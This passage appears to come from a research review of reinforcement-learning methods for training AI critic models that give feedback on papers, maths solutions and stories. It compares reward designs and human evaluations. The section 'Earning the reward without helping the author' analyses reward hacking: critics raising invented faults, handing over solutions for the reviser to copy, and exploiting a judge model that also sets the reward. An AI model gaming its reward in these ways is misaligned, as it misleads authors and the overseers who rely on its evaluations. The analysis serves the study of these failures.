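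For the next stage, GPT-5.4 wrote a rubric for each weakness, based on reference answers and the imitation-trained model's mistakes. Feedback that failed any compulsory item earned no reward, and the remaining items carried different weights. The table compares this reward with simpler ones, using scores from GPT-5.4.

| Training | Statement of the weakness | Suggestions for revision |
|---|---|---|
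| Imitation only | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| Same checklist for every paper | 60.7 | 61.0 |
| Judge's opinion, no checklist | 65.1 | 68.7 |
| Checklist for each weakness | 69.3 | 73.4 |

Adding a general checklist to imitation made almost no difference. A critic can satisfy an item such as "gives a concrete suggestion" with a stock phrase, because the item applies to every paper, whereas "notices that the comparison group sat a harder test" requires the critic to have read the report.

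Graduate-level annotators slightly favoured the trained model's suggestions over GPT-5.1's, giving them a win rate of 56.8% with ties counted as half. On technical accuracy the two models were nearly equal, with a win rate of 51.3% for the trained model. Ma and colleagues therefore claim that its suggestions are more useful for revision, but not that its technical judgement is better.

Their test does little to show whether the model can tell which weaknesses matter most, because the prompt told it what type of weakness to look for. The training data also came from weaknesses that authors had been able to answer. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out methodological flaws that nobody can repair. The harder test would be such a flaw if the tutored pupils had left the school before anyone could test them again.

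### Earning the reward without helping the author

A critic can sometimes earn these rewards with an invented fault. In Tang and colleagues' system, a critic that rejects a wrong solution for a false reason earns the full verdict reward. It can also earn part of the repair reward, because a model that tries again may succeed whatever the critique said. Suppose revisions reach the right answer 20% of the time after a false criticism and 35% of the time after an accurate one. Only the 15-point difference comes from the accuracy of the criticism.

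With eight revisions per critique, chance makes that difference hard to see. The typical random error in the first figure is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20\times0.80}{8}}\approx0.14,$$

or 14 points, almost as large as the difference itself. The false criticism will often earn as much as the accurate one. Over thousands of examples the accurate critiques should still come out ahead, but the lesson is much weaker than the reward formula suggests.

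Training critics on both sound and flawed work discourages false alarms. Tang and colleagues kept at most one right and one wrong solution to each problem, so a critic that rejected everything would have lost about half its verdict reward. The story critics lacked this protection because none of their three rewards measured whether a criticism was true. Even so, human raters gave the lowest mark for constructiveness to only 2.8% of the trained critic's feedback, compared with 3.9% before training.

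Ma and colleagues measured invented faults more directly by asking about 360 weaknesses that the papers didn't have. The model, which had seen no examples of this kind in training, correctly reported nothing in 78.3% of cases and raised an unsupported criticism in the rest. It still answered 95.4% of the time when the weakness was real, so it didn't reach the 78.3% by declining to answer most questions.

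A critic can also earn a repair reward by solving the maths problem and stating the result, which the reviser can copy without understanding the mistake. Tang and colleagues removed critiques that risked this from the imitation examples, but their reward formula doesn't penalise it, so reinforcement learning could bring such critiques back. The equivalent in writing is a critique that supplies the rewritten paragraph. This may help an author with a deadline, but Stahl and colleagues warn that writers who get ready-made solutions may stop working out the problems for themselves.

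These failures are harder to detect when the same model provides the reward and measures the result. In Ma and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 rewrote the training examples, wrote the checklists, scored the critic's answers and did most of the final judging. If it scores a certain kind of suggestion too highly, the critic will learn to make that kind of suggestion, and GPT-5.4 will score the change as an improvement. Human annotators and a Claude model reached broadly similar conclusions, which makes a serious distortion less likely.

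Stahl and colleagues used human ratings as the reward for their story critics, which let them train on ordinary stories, and evaluated the critics with ratings and rankings. StoryFeedback's deliberately damaged stories could have provided a more independent test. They could have counted how often a critic noticed a missing sentence and how often it reported one in an undamaged story, which would have depended much less on a judge's taste.
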